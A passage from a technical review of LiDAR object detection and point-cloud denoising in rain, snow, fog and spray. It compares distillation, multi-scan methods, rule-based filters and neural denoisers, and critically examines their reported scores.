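Simulated weather offers something that real recordings rarely do, the same scene with and without rain. *Distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another, makes use of this. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Sunshine to Rainstorm*, first trained a teacher on clear scans and fixed its weights. A student then received the same scans with simulated rain and tyre spray and learned in three additional ways:

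1. For each labelled object, the student's internal features had to resemble the teacher's.
2. Where the teacher was at least 50% confident of an object, the student's boxes and confidence had to match.
3. The student paid a penalty for confident boxes that contained many simulated rain points.

Forcing the features to match makes little sense if the rain has removed most of the object's points. Huang and colleagues therefore weighted each object by how similar its clear and rainy points were in shape and number. The weight for the number of points is tanh(m/d), where m is the smaller count and d is the difference between the two counts. A car that drops from 100 points to 50 has a weight of 0.76, and one that drops to 10 has 0.11. Copying the features lowered the score by 0.5 points without the weighting and raised it by 2.0 points with it.

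The next table shows mean AP for vehicles and pedestrians on about 3,000 real rainy scans from Waymo, at the dataset's harder difficulty level.

| Detector | Clear-trained | With simulated rain | With simulated rain and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel R-CNN | 55.8 | 56.6 | 60.1 |
| PV-RCNN++ | 56.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 |
| DSVT | 60.4 | 61.0 | 63.6 |

Simulated rain adds at most one point, and distillation adds another 2.0 to 3.5. Pedestrian detection improves more than vehicle detection, gaining 6.5 points with Voxel R-CNN. Scores in clear weather also rise by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Training takes 24% longer for DSVT and 54% longer for PV-RCNN++, but the finished detector runs at its usual speed because it no longer needs the teacher.

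The kind of error that rain causes may be one reason training helps here. Voxel R-CNN's precision on vehicles dropped from 46.8% in clear weather to 33.6% in rain, while its recall fell only from 87.3% to 83.2%. Rain therefore mainly caused false detections, which a network can learn to suppress. In a smaller experiment, the penalty for boxes full of rain points cut false detections by 18%. These gains may not carry over to dense fog, which leaves much less usable data. The comparison also lacks repeated runs, and the clear and rainy scans come from different parts of the Waymo dataset, so some of the improvement may reflect better handling of sparse scans in general.

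### Training without a weather model

*Domain generalisation* aims to prepare a network for conditions absent from its training data. It alters clear scans in general ways, such as by deleting points, shifting them slightly or combining parts of several scans, rather than simulating fog or snow. *Source-Only Cross-Weather LiDAR via Geometry-Aware Point Drop* (2025) adds information about each point's neighbourhood so that the network performs better when weather leaves fewer points on a surface. The paper criticises earlier augmentations for not preserving the continuity of surfaces in sparse scans. Such methods are usually tested on SemanticSTF, where the network must label every point. SemanticSTF scores can't be converted into AP for boxes, and a network can label half a car's points correctly without finding the car's edges.

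More clear-weather data may help a detector as much as simulated weather. In the CADC+ experiment, adding automatically labelled clear scans to the training set raised the clear-trained detector's score in snow by 3.7 points, slightly more than training on snowy scans instead did. A team with many unlabelled clear recordings should probably try this before building a simulator.

### Using several scans

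A snowflake that blocks a beam in one scan has usually gone by the next, so a detector that reads several scans can fill in what a single one misses. If flakes hide a spot on a car half the time, independently in each scan, the chance that five scans all miss it is about 3%. Uniform fog, however, weakens the same echo in every scan. Combining point clouds cannot recover an echo that the sensor has already discarded, though summing the raw waveforms from many pulses could bring it out.

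van Kempen, Stegmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Lidar-based Object Detection in Adverse Weather using Offset Sequences in Time*, compared ways of giving a detector two successive scans. They merged the points, merged the features that the network extracts from each scan, or used a memory module that carries features from one scan to the next. In some versions they skipped a random number of scans between the two during training, so that the network could not rely on a fixed time interval. The table gives mean AP over all classes at an IoU of 0.5.

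| Method | STF | CADC | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scan | 56.7 | 64.1 | 51.0 |
| Merged points | 1.5 | 51.3 | 38.7 |
| Merged features | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Merged features, random skipping | 59.0 | 67.2 | 47.4 |
| Memory module, random skipping | 58.3 | 68.0 | 62.3 |

The best versions gain 2.3 points on STF and 3.9 on CADC, but take about 70 to 80% longer per input. A score of zero suggests that training failed, so it isn't evidence that a second scan is useless. Van Kempen and colleagues merged the points without correcting for the car's own movement, so parked cars appeared twice in different places. Their STF samples were also often far apart in time. A proper comparison would first align the scans.

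The gains also do not show that the extra scan helps specifically against weather. The detectors were trained on all of STF's conditions together, and the scores for its 281 test scans are not separated by weather. The largest gain, 11.3 points, was on nuScenes, where most of the data were recorded in clear weather, and the same detector lost 4.6 points there at the stricter IoU of 0.75. VoxelNeXt merges five scans and still lost 9.4 points in the CADC+ experiment. Using several scans may well reduce the harm from falling snow, but a test would have to compare one scan with several in both clear and snowy weather, using the same detector on the same roads.

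## Training a neural network to remove weather points

A detector trained on simulated weather has to learn both to find cars and to ignore weather points. A denoiser does the second task by deleting weather points before the scan reaches the detector. Some denoisers apply fixed rules. Others are neural networks, which need training data, so they are worth the effort only where fixed rules fail.

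*A Survey of Deep Learning-Based Point Cloud Denoising* (Wang, Fei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes networks that delete bad points from those that move them back onto a surface. Moving points makes sense for a handheld scanner whose measurements are slightly off. A point reflected from a snowflake 5 m from the sensor gives no information about the distance of the wall behind it, so weather denoisers delete such points.

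### Filters that follow rules

DROR deletes points that have too few neighbours within a search radius. It sets this radius to a multiple of the gap between neighbouring beams, so the radius grows with distance. For a sensor that takes 1,800 measurements per turn, the beams are 0.2° apart and the gap is 3.5 cm at 10 m and 17 cm at 50 m. A point on a wall therefore has about as many neighbours within the radius at either distance, while a lone snowflake has hardly any.

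DSOR, the filter by Kurup and Bos, measures how far away the neighbours are. It calculates the mean distance from each point to its k nearest neighbours, then the average μ and standard deviation σ of these distances over the whole scan. It keeps a point at range R if the point's own mean distance is below

(μ + sσ) × r × R

where s and r are constants that the user sets. (One sentence in the paper states the rule the wrong way round, but the algorithm is correct.)

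Most snowflakes return faint echoes, so LIOR marks every point below an intensity threshold as snow, then restores those with enough close neighbours. According to *4DenoiseNet* (Seppänen, Ojala and Tammi, 2022), LIOR still deletes real points on light-absorbing and semi-transparent surfaces. Kurup and Bos argue that it also leaves some snow in place, because points in dense snow have enough close neighbours to be restored, and flakes near the sensor can return echoes strong enough to exceed the threshold.

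Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *IDSOR*, let the weight of the intensity depend on distance. They simulated rain and snow at several rates and fitted a curve f(R) to the distances of the resulting weather points. The curve peaks at about 2.7 m and has a mean of 5.1 m. IDSOR keeps a point if its mean distance to its neighbours is below

s × T × (1 − w × h)

T is the same kind of threshold as μ + sσ above, h is 1 minus the point's intensity divided by the highest in the scan, and w is ρf(R) / (ρf(R) + 1). The user sets ρ higher for worse weather. With ρ at 20, w is 0.74 at 3 m. To be kept at that distance, a point with no measurable intensity must have neighbours about four times as close as the brightest point in the scan must. At 30 m, w is practically zero, so intensity no longer matters.

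In Yan and Bengtsson's scan of a railway level crossing with simulated rain, DSOR deleted the signal towers and thinned out the rails, while IDSOR largely kept both. But IDSOR may delete parts of distant cars that DSOR would keep. LiDAR points lie twice as far apart at 80 m as at 40 m, and IDSOR's threshold stops growing once w has fallen to zero, while DSOR's keeps growing in proportion to distance. The level-crossing scan would not show this weakness if all the important objects were close to the sensor.

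### Why dense fog defeats the rules

All four filters rely on weather points having few close neighbours. This holds for most snowflakes beyond the first few metres, but not for fog, because neighbouring beams record fog at similar distances. At 5 m, beams separated by 0.2° are only 1.7 cm apart, so the fog points can form a surface as dense as a real object.

In *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019), Heinzler, Piewak and colleagues tested DROR in a chamber with 30 m of visibility. It left most of the fog in front of the car and deleted single distant points that weren't caused by the weather. Requiring more neighbours would probably not help, because a half-hidden pedestrian may have fewer points than the fog in front of them. Intensity alone can't reliably separate fog from objects either, because the echo from fog can be stronger than the one from the object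 behind it.

Snow causes the same problem over a shorter distance. It forms dense clusters close to the sensor and scatters farther out, according to *Generalizing Unsupervised Lidar Odometry Model from Normal to Snowy Weather Conditions*. Tyre spray is also dense, and Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023) found in *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data* that both DROR and DSOR did worse in spray than in snow.

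A person can often recognise a fog bank in such a scan by its shape, faintness and position around the car. Heinzler and colleagues trained a neural network to combine clues like these.

### How WeatherNet reads a scan

The neural network WeatherNet labels each point as clear, rain or fog. It takes each scan as a range image with 32 rows, one for each laser of a Velodyne VLP-32C, and 1,800 columns, one for each 0.2° of horizontal angle. Each pixel holds a distance and an intensity.

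WeatherNet is a slimmed-down version of LiLaNet, a network that sorts LiDAR points into 13 classes. With only three classes to separate, Heinzler and colleagues could use fewer layers. They also made two additions:

- *Dilated convolutions.* A convolution calculates a new value for each pixel from a small window around it, using the same weights everywhere in the image. A dilated convolution skips pixels to spread the window out. A 3 × 3 window that uses every second pixel covers an area of 5 × 5 with the same nine weights, so the network can compare a point with a wider neighbourhood at little extra cost.
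- *Dropout.* During training, this switches off a random selection of the network's internal features at each step, so that it cannot rely too heavily on any one of them.

### Automatic labels from a climate chamber

Training such a network requires a label for every point, and people cannot reliably label scans taken in fog. Annotators usually check a LiDAR scan against a camera image, but the image does not show individual droplets. Heinzler and colleagues therefore generated the labels automatically.

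They set up four street scenes with cars, mannequins and traffic signs in the Cerema chamber. After recording each scene in clear air, they recorded it in fog with 10 to 100 m of visibility and in rain of 15, 33 and 55 mm an hour. Nothing moved, so each beam should have hit the same surface as before. A point at distance d is a weather point if

|d − dₖ| > 35 cm for every clear reference scan k

where dₖ is the distance that the same laser measured in the same direction. If a beam hit a wall at 18 m in clear air, a point at 17.8 m counts as clear and one at 6 m as fog or rain, depending on the recording. (The printed formula has the inequality reversed and would label the wall as weather.)

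To check the labels, Heinzler and colleagues split the clear recordings in half and labelled each half against the other. The procedure wrongly marked 0.367% of the pixels as weather, or about 35 pixels in the 60° forward view used for training. This check cannot detect the opposite error, in which the procedure labels a droplet less than 35 cm in front of a surface as part of that surface.

In the chamber, the points labeled as weather and those labeled as clear added up to the number of points in clear air, so the fog replaced some points without reducing the total. On an open road, many beams return nothing. A network trained only on chamber data would have few examples of such gaps.

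### Rain and fog on road scans

To add variety, Heinzler and colleagues put simulated weather into clear road scans, which gives exact labels because the program records which points it changes. For fog, they started from the model that STF's creators had fitted to chamber measurements. By their account, the original scene showed through in that model's simulated fog, so they instead drew the intensities of fog points at random from a log-normal distribution fitted to the labelled fog points from the chamber.

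For rain, Heinzler and colleagues set the attenuation coefficient to 0.01 per metre and the *scatter rate*, the chance that a point becomes a raindrop, to 7.5%. They chose 7.5% because it kept the training stable and matched the number of false points in natural rain. In the chamber, the rate had been 10.61% at 15 mm an hour, 0.73% at 33 and 4.70% at 55. The lightest rain gave the most false points, probably because of the chamber's nozzles, as in the rain tests by Montalban and colleagues.

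The rain model's published algorithm draws drop distances uniformly from zero to the sensor's maximum range in that weather, but real rain and snow points cluster close to the sensor. It also doesn't seem to check that a drop lies in front of the object it replaces. Both issues are worth reviewing before reusing the model.

### What WeatherNet's scores measure

The next table gives the mean IoU over the three classes. For each class, the IoU compares the points that the network assigns to the class with the points labelled as that class. LiLaNet and the two versions of RangeNet are general networks for labelling points. DROR needs no training, so it has a single score.

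| Method | Parameters | Chamber scans only | Clear road scans added | Road scans with simulated weather added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROR | None to train | 34.15 | – | – |
| RangeNet21 | 38.5 million | 76.35 | 84.87 | 83.46 |
| RangeNet53 | 66.2 million | 81.09 | 89.48 | 89.35 |
| LiLaNet | 7.8 million | 83.48 | 88.39 | 91.14 |
| WeatherNet | 1.5 million | 89.11 | 88.29 | 91.03 |

WeatherNet is clearly the best network when all are trained only on chamber scans. With the augmented road scans, LiLaNet matches it but needs five times as many parameters. Simulated weather helps some networks but not others. Both versions of RangeNet do slightly better with clear road scans than with augmented ones, so they probably needed additional street scenes more than simulated weather.

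The test set is large, but its road scans are all clear, and all its rain and fog come from one of the four chamber scenes. That scene was not used for training, but the training data included other scenes from the same chamber, with the same nozzles. A score of 91 is therefore weak evidence of how well the networks would handle fog on a road.

DROR's mean IoU of 34.15 understates how well the rule-based filter works. It averages an IoU of 88 for clear points with about 7 each for fog and rain, which DROR can't tell apart. Heinzler and colleagues also kept DROR's published settings, changing only the angle between beams. When Piroli and colleagues tested DROR on the same chamber data, it removed 67.65% of the weather points, and 57.92% of the points it removed were weather, which corresponds to an IoU of about 45 for weather points. By the same calculation, their own network reaches 88, so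 learning still has a large advantage, though smaller than the tenfold one the original comparison implies.

Most of WeatherNet's errors come from confusing rain with fog. These errors lower its score but don't affect denoising, because a denoiser deletes both kinds of point.

Heinzler and colleagues judged results by eye for all but the static scenes. In a foggy chamber scene with a moving pedestrian and cyclist, WeatherNet kept both, while RangeNet53 deleted most of their points. The two networks' mean IoUs still differ by less than two percentage points, because a pedestrian has so few points that losing them hardly changes the average. They also show one road scene, in light natural rain, where the version trained with simulated weather found more of the raindrops and deleted fewer points from a parked or passing car.

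### Comparing a scan with the previous one

WeatherNet processes one scan at a time, and in a single scan a snowflake and the tip of a branch can look identical. By the next scan, the branch is still there, but the flake has fallen 10 to 20 cm, which is several times the beam's width at a range of 10 m.

4DenoiseNet, the network by Seppänen and colleagues, identifies snow by comparing consecutive scans. For each point, it finds the nearest points in the previous scan and calculates how far and in which direction they have shifted. Points on the same car shift by similar amounts, but the shifts between unrelated flakes are random.

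Two neighbouring pixels in a range image can be 20 m apart in space if one lies on a car's edge and the other on the wall behind it, and an ordinary convolution mixes them. 4DenoiseNet instead searches the surrounding pixels for the points closest in range to the central pixel and applies its weights to those.

Real scans with labelled snow were scarce, so Seppänen and colleagues created SnowyKITTI by applying the snowfall simulation of Hahner and colleagues to more than 40,000 KITTI scans. In simulated heavy snow, the full network reached an IoU of 97.7 for snow points. It reached 86.6 without the previous scan, 66.6 without the nearest-neighbour search, and 56.2 without either. WeatherNet, which also has neither, scored 86.5 on the same test. The stripped-down network was evidently poor, so the comparison exaggerates how much the two ideas would improve a well-designed network.

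All these figures come from tests on snow generated by the same simulator as the training snow. Seppänen and colleagues judged the results on real snow by eye, using CADC scans. Fog would probably be harder for this design because a shell of uniform fog stays around the car from one scan to the next, so its points would shift smoothly, much like those of a solid surface.

### Training without labels

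Simulated snow comes with labels but may not look like real snow, and real snow is laborious to label. Several networks learn from unlabelled snowy scans instead. Each replaces the labels with an assumption about how snow differs from solid objects.

*LiSnowNet* (Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson, 2022) assumes that a clean range image is easy to compress. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, and a wavelet transform describes it as averages and differences at several scales. For a smooth wall, most of the numbers in either description are close to zero. An isolated snowflake appears as a spike, which makes many of them larger.

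Take four neighbouring pixels on a wall 20 m away. The simplest wavelet transform, the Haar transform, turns the distances 20, 20, 20, 20 into the coefficients 40, 0, 0, 0. If a flake changes one distance to 5, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to about 51 instead of 40. LiSnowNet outputs a correction to the image, and its training minimises

a × (Fourier sum + wavelet sum)/2 + (1 − a) × size of the correction

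The last term stops the network from blanking out the scene. In the example, removing the flake requires a correction of 15, but with a at about 0.98, as in the published network, this counts for far less than the reduction of 11 in the wavelet sum.

Before training, the program takes the cube root of all distances so that the first 25 m, where most of the snow is, fill more of the scale. After training, a point counts as snow if the correction moves it farther away and makes it brighter, and the product of the two changes is large enough. The published conditions have the opposite signs, which would select points that are too far away and too bright.

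**SLiDE.** Bae, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *SLiDE*, assume that snow is hard to predict from its surroundings. They hide random pixels and train one network to fill in the missing distances from the neighbouring pixels. Another network sees the complete image and predicts how wrong each guess will be. If e is the error of the guess and φ the predicted difficulty, the two networks together minimise

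√2 × e / exp(φ) + φ

For a given error e, the loss is smallest when φ = ln(√2 × e). With distances in metres, a pixel on a wall that the first network predicts with an error of 5 cm should get a φ of −2.6, and a snowflake that it misplaces by 10 m should get 2.6. Points with a high φ are classified as snow. Dividing the error by exp(φ) also reduces the influence of snowflakes on the first network, which could never learn to predict them.

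The edges of objects are also hard to predict, since a hidden pixel there could lie on an object or on the background. A network that makes one guess predicts a distance in between, which is wrong either way. Bae and colleagues let the network make several guesses and counted only the best, which raised the IoU for snow from 65.8 to 79.6. On the same test scans, DROR reached 33.7, and WeatherNet reached 84.0 after training on 23,908 labelled scans. With only 239 labelled scans, WeatherNet dropped to 41.4, while a version of SLiDE that also used those labels reached 82.4, making it the more attractive option for a team that can label a few hundred scans.

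**LIORNet.** Park and Shim (2026), in *LIORNet*, start from the rules of the older filters and use them to produce approximate labels, known as pseudo-labels. Their program first discards points on or below the ground and points more than 71 m away, which they calculate to be the limit for detecting snow. It then applies four rules:

1. A point is a candidate for snow if its intensity is at or below a threshold that depends on distance.
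2. A candidate with a reflectivity above zero is an object. Reflectivity is a separate output of the sensor that estimates how reflective the surface is.
3. A candidate on an edge in the range image is an object.
4. A candidate with many neighbours within a set radius is an object.

A U-Net++ network, which combines coarse and fine views of an image, learns to reproduce these labels from the distance, intensity and reflectivity of each pixel. It can improve on the rules where their mistakes are random, because it learns only what the labels have in common. But it is likely to learn their systematic mistakes too, such as Rule 4 always labeling dense snow near the car as an object.

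Park and Shim also gave each rule its own term in the training objective, but two of these terms cannot do much. The printed formulas for intensity and reflectivity are identical, so one only doubles the weight of the other. The density term passes no gradient to the network, so it cannot change the network's weights. In the published test, which removed one term at a time, precision fell from 0.67 to about 0.39 without the density term, but probably because that run also lacked the final clean-up step, a rule that restores distant points. Removing that step alone lowered precision to 0.40. If the other runs lacked it too, the density and reflectivity terms made almost no difference, as the formulas suggest, while removing the edge term cut precision to 0.20.

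All three methods depend on labels to some extent. Bae and colleagues count a point as snow if its φ exceeds a threshold, which they chose by its score on labelled validation scans. Park and Shim report an "optimal" distance of 20 m for their clean-up step on WADS, and Yu and colleagues report an "optimal" value of a. Both groups almost certainly needed labels to find these values. All three methods also share DROR's assumption that snow does not fit in with its neighbours. A smooth shell of fog is easy to compress and to predict from the surrounding pixels, so LiSnowNet and SLiDE would probably leave much of it in place.

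### Treating weather as an outlier

A network trained to recognise snow may fail to recognise spray, and nobody can collect every kind of weather in advance. Piroli and colleagues therefore treat weather points as *outliers*, meaning anything that does not look like a known solid object. Their network, AWNet, gives each point a raw score z for every class of object. They combine the scores into an energy:

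E = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

A point that fits one class well might have the scores 8, 1 and 0, which give an energy of −8. A point that fits none might have −6, −7 and −6, which give an energy of about 5. During training, a penalty pushes the energy of solid objects below −5 and that of weather points above 5. After training, AWNet marks every point whose energy is above a threshold as weather. It still needs labelled weather points for training, but Piroli and colleagues hoped that training on one kind of weather would be enough to detect others.

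They tested this on snow scans from WADS, nuScenes scans with simulated fog, and SemanticSpray, a set of 16,565 scans of vehicles on wet surfaces that they labelled by hand. The table shows the percentage of good points that each network would delete with its threshold set to catch 95% of the weather points. Particle-VoxelNet is an older network designed for smoke and dust.

| Trained on | Tested on | WeatherNet | Particle-VoxelNet | AWNet |
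|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Spray | 33.9 | 18.2 | 0.9 |
| Spray | Snow | 58.6 | 23.1 | 7.2 |
| Simulated fog | Spray | 65.1 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
| Simulated fog | Snow | 59.0 | 10.1 | 4.5 |

AWNet transfers best in every row, but the energy score is only one of the reasons. Piroli and colleagues also trained the other networks on snow with the energy penalty and tested them on spray. The penalty improved the figure for Particle-VoxelNet, which takes voxels as input, from 18.2 to 5.0, but for WeatherNet, which takes range images, only from 33.9 to 31.6.

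Pretraining also helped AWNet keep good points. Without it, AWNet would have deleted 5.7% of them in spray, about the same as Particle-VoxelNet with the energy penalty. Piroli and colleagues pretrained the network on clear nuScenes scans, which, like the spray recordings, come from a 32-channel LiDAR. AWNet may have learned from them what solid objects look like, or only what 32-channel scans look like.

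The figures also depend on using the right threshold for each test set, which a developer wouldn't know in an unfamiliar kind of weather. Piroli and colleagues show that snow and spray receive similar energies, so one threshold could work for both, but they don't show the same for natural fog.

### Working on points in space

In *TripleMixer*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2024) also avoid range images, arguing that they lose spatial information. Their network first averages the points within each 10 cm cube and compares each average with its nearest neighbours. It then projects the resulting features onto three planes, seen from above, the front and the side, and uses wavelets to separate broad shapes from fine detail, where most of the noise is. Finally, it mixes the features from all planes and scales to classify each point.

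Removing the neighbour comparison lowered the IoU for snow on WADS from 90.7 to 89.8. Removing the wavelet step lowered it to 89.4, and removing the final mixing lowered it to 90.5. These differences are small and come from single runs. Cylinder3D, a general network for labelling LiDAR points, reached 90.1 after training on the same scans. A network's exact design seems to matter little once it works on points in space and is trained on real labels.

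The project's simulated data may be more useful than the network. Zhao and colleagues applied Hahner and colleagues' snow and fog simulations, and LISA's rain simulation, to SemanticKITTI and nuScenes, producing about 215,000 scans in which every point that the simulator moved has a weather label. However, they tested the network on simulated scans only after training it on simulated scans, and on WADS only after training it on WADS. They did not train it on simulated snow and test it on the real snow in WADS, which is the case that matters to a team without labels.

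### Moving to a new sensor

A denoiser can fail on a new LiDAR even in familiar weather. Park and Shim applied filters and networks, with their settings from WADS and CADC, to their own recordings of snowfall in Inje in South Korea, Luleå in Sweden and Copenhagen. DROR deleted most of the real points because its search radius did not match the sensor's resolution. LIOR left much of the snow because its fixed intensity threshold did not suit the new sensors. LiSnowNet did better but missed some snow, and LIORNet removed the snow along with some roadside leaves. The recordings have no labels, so they judged the results by eye.

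Networks that use range images depend on the sensor's resolution and intensity scale. The lasers are 0.44° apart vertically in the KITTI sensor and 1.25° apart in the CADC sensor. At 30 m, neighbouring rows are 23 cm apart for KITTI and 65 cm apart for CADC, so a window of 3 × 3 pixels covers a much taller part of the scene in CADC. Voxels have a fixed size in metres, which may be why the voxel networks transferred better between the snow and spray recordings.

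Intensity is easier to deal with because a developer can leave it out. The networks that Seppänen and colleagues trained on KITTI relied on that dataset's intensity scale, and 4DenoiseNet worked better on CADC after they retrained it on distances and coordinates alone. But leaving out intensity removes information that LIOR, LiSnowNet and LIORNet all depend on, so it makes sense only when no snowy scans from the new sensor are available.

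A change of surroundings can reduce a network's accuracy as much as a change of sensor. Piroli and colleagues found that networks trained on the chamber data used for WeatherNet performed poorly on outdoor scans with a 360-degree view. They attribute this to the narrow field of view of the chamber scans and to the chamber's internal structure.

It is safest to train on the new sensor's own scans, and the method Bae and colleagues used to make test data is a simple way to do this. They recorded the same outdoor view with a stationary LiDAR in clear weather and in snow. They labelled a point as snow if it was closer than the clear reference by more than a set margin, or if the clear scan had no point in that direction. This works like the chamber method but needs no chamber, and it also covers beams that point at the sky. They then inserted the labelled flakes into clear road scans wherever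 a flake was closer than the object behind it.

Snowflakes recorded by a parked sensor and inserted into other scans have the right intensities and distances for that sensor, so the method doesn't need the manufacturer's secret constants. It should work for fog too, as long as the reference scan comes from the same spot. But a parked sensor does not record the snow and spray that traffic throws up, and the inserted flakes do not weaken the echoes from surrounding objects. A team should therefore keep some labelled scans from real drives for testing, preferably from a different snowfall.

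## Judging a denoiser and its effect on detection

A denoiser can leave weather points in the scan or delete parts of the scene. Both errors are easy to count when every point is labeled, as in WADS. *Recall* is the share of the weather points that the denoiser removes. *Precision* is the share of the removed points that are weather points. Neither is enough alone, because a denoiser can get perfect recall by deleting the whole scan, or perfect precision by deleting a single snowflake. Runtime also matters, because a LiDAR produces a new scan every 50 to 100 milliseconds and the detector can't start until the denoiser has finished.

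### Scores on WADS

Park and Shim measured all three on WADS for their network LIORNet and several other denoisers. One of these, D-LIOR, is a version of LIOR that adjusts its intensity threshold from scan to scan. The last two columns of the table show what the average scores would mean for a scan with 10,000 snow points.

| Denoiser | Precision | Recall | Runtime | Snow points removed | Real points removed |
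|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROR | 0.764 | 0.745 | 3,505 ms | 7,450 | about 2,300 |
| LIOR | 0.827 | 0.908 | 208 ms | 9,080 | about 1,900 |
| D-LIOR | 0.918 | 0.875 | 116 ms | 8,750 | about 780 |
| LiSnowNet | 0.951 | 0.842 | 5 ms | 8,420 | about 430 |
| LIORNet | 0.672 | 0.920 | 23 ms | 9,200 | about 4,490 |

LIORNet removes 92% of the snow points, which is 9,200. These make up 67.2% of everything it removes, so the total is 9,200 / 0.672, or about 13,690, and the other 4,490 points are real. LiSnowNet leaves 780 more snow points in the scan but deletes about 4,060 fewer real ones. (The paper's conclusion credits LIORNet with higher precision and lower recall than its rivals, the reverse of these measurements.)

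At 100 km/h, a car travels 97 m in the 3.5 seconds that DROR needs here. That runtime depends more on the implementation than on the method. Gupta, Lilienthal and Andreasson (2025), in *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy*, rewrote DROR to search for neighbours on four processor threads in parallel. Their version processed a scan of about 117,000 points in 51 ms, nearly seventy times faster. That is too slow for a sensor that delivers 20 scans a second, but fast enough for one that delivers 10.

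Accuracy figures also vary between papers. DROR's precision and recall on WADS are 0.76 and 0.75 in Park and Shim's test, 0.70 and 0.90 in Zhao and colleagues' test, and 0.81 and 0.66 in Gupta and colleagues' test. Different settings for the search radius and the number of neighbours could explain this, since a stricter filter removes more snow but also more of the scene. One denoiser's lead over DROR in one paper therefore can't be compared with another denoiser's lead in a different paper.

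Training data matter far more for a neural network. When Zhao and colleagues retrained 4DenoiseNet on WADS, it reached a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.86. Gupta and colleagues used the published version, which was trained on the simulated snow in SnowyKITTI, and got 0.35 and 0.32. Those figures correspond to an IoU of about 20%, whereas the same design had scored 97.7% in simulated heavy snow. DROR's precision and recall in their test correspond to an IoU of 57%. Gupta and colleagues blame the heavier snow in WADS, but the change of LiDAR, with its different intensity scale, is at least as likely a cause. Either way, a team that trains a denoiser only on simulated snow should not expect it to score as well on real snow.

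### Whether recall matters more than precision

Park and Shim argue that recall is the more important score. They point out that the scans LIORNet has cleaned still show road edges and walls, and that snow makes up only a small part of a scan, at most about 10,000 of 65,536 points. They therefore rank the denoisers by an F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

LIORNet ranks fourth of the five at β = 1, where precision and recall count equally, but first at β = 5, where recall counts 25 times as much as precision. At β = 5, the formula gives LIORNet 0.907 (the published score is 0.913), barely above the 0.905 for LIOR, a rule-based filter from 2020. LIORNet outscores LIOR only when recall counts more than about 19 times as much as precision.

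Precision matters because snow points are scarce. In the scan with 10,000 snow points, LIORNet deletes about 8% of the real points. If it deleted the same shares of snow and real points in light snow, a scan with only 100 snow points would lose 92 of them and about 5,300 real points.

The harm from deleting real points depends on where they are. A LiDAR with 64 channels, a vertical field of view of 45° and 1,024 measurements per turn records only about seven points on a pedestrian 40 m away. A denoiser that deletes four or five of them has practically removed the person from the scan. LIORNet's clean-up step prevents this error because, in the tested version, it restores every point beyond 20 m.

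All of LIORNet's wrong deletions therefore lie within 20 m, where objects have more points. At 15 m, the same pedestrian has about 50. Losing 8% of points would be harmless if the loss were spread evenly across objects, but that is unlikely. LIORNet's training labels treat faint points as candidates for snow, so a person in a dark coat could lose far more points than a person in a bright one, which a picture of intact walls and kerbs would not show.

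Precision gives every wrongly deleted point the same weight, whether it lies on a twig or a pedestrian. Gupta and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the points on objects such as vehicles and pedestrians each filter deleted. The DDIOR filter in the next table combines distance and intensity.

| Filter | Weather | Precision | Recall | Object points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROR | Real snow | 0.81 | 0.66 | 1.2% |
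| DSOR | Real snow | 0.61 | 0.89 | 6.2% |
| LIOR | Real snow | 0.60 | 0.80 | 15.3% |
| DDIOR | Real snow | 0.69 | 0.90 | 13.9% |
| DSOR | Simulated fog | 0.92 | 0.98 | 15.2% |

DSOR and LIOR have almost the same precision in snow, but LIOR deletes two and a half times as many object points. DSOR's precision is much higher in fog than in snow, even though it deletes more of the objects in fog. This is because dense fog produces more weather points, so they make up a larger share of the points the filter removes.

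DSOR's high recall may not carry over to real fog. The fog came from Hahner's simulator, whose random scatter leaves many fog points without close neighbours, and a smoother shell of real fog would be harder to remove. DSOR and DROR also shortened the range of the foggy scans by about 60%, because the few remaining distant points had too few neighbours to pass the filters.

### DROR in front of seven detectors

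Counting points doesn't measure how much a cleaner scan improves detection. Hahner and colleagues tested this effect directly in their snow experiments by running DROR on the STF scans before detection.

| AP for moderate cars | Heavy snow | Light snow | Clear weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN without DROR | 39.69 | 41.13 | 45.36 |
| PV-RCNN with DROR | 38.57 | 39.33 | 41.44 |
| Average change for seven detectors | −0.9 | −2.6 | −3.5 |

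DROR lowered the AP of all seven detectors in all three conditions. Hahner and colleagues attribute this to the real points it deletes. Dreissig and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that weather augmentation works better than denoising, but add that neural networks might close the gap.

The averages suggest that the problem is DROR more than denoising in general. Clear scans contain no snow, so the loss of 3.5 points there comes only from damage to real objects. If DROR does the same damage in snow, removing the snow must have raised the score by about 0.9 points in light snow and 2.6 in heavy snow. The gain in heavy snow is about twice the detectors' average gain from training on simulated snow. These estimates are rough because the damage may differ between clear and snowy scans.

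In heavy snow, DROR improved four of the seven detectors within 30 m, with an average gain of 0.6 points. Between 30 and 50 m, the average loss was 2.2 points. PointPillars gained 2.1 points within 30 m and lost 5.4 between 30 and 50 m. Restricting the filter to the first 20 or 30 m, where most snow points are, would avoid the loss at longer range. DROR still would not be safe to leave on permanently, because in clear weather it lowered scores by an average of 3.8 points even within 30 m.

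The dual-return filter from the fog experiments on STF, which keeps only points present in both the strongest and the last return, is much gentler. In dense fog, it improved car detection slightly and raised AP for pedestrians by an average of 0.7 points, although one of the five detectors got worse at finding pedestrians. In clear weather, no detector's score for cars changed by more than 0.15 points. The filter can remove real points, since a beam that clips a signpost and then hits a wall can return the post as its strongest echo and the wall as its last, but such losses evidently matter little for cars. The filter needs little computation and does almost no harm, but it works only with a sensor that outputs both returns.

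### A more favourable test of the same filters

Gupta and colleagues got a better result from DROR. They ran six rule-based filters in front of a PointPillars detector trained on nuScenes and tested it on real snow from CADC and on simulated fog. Only the filters that adapt to distance improved detection, and only within roughly the first 10 m. DROR and DSOR did best in snow, and DDIOR and DSOR in fog. Only 11% of the pedestrians in CADC are within that range, so filtering improved pedestrian detection much less than vehicle detection.

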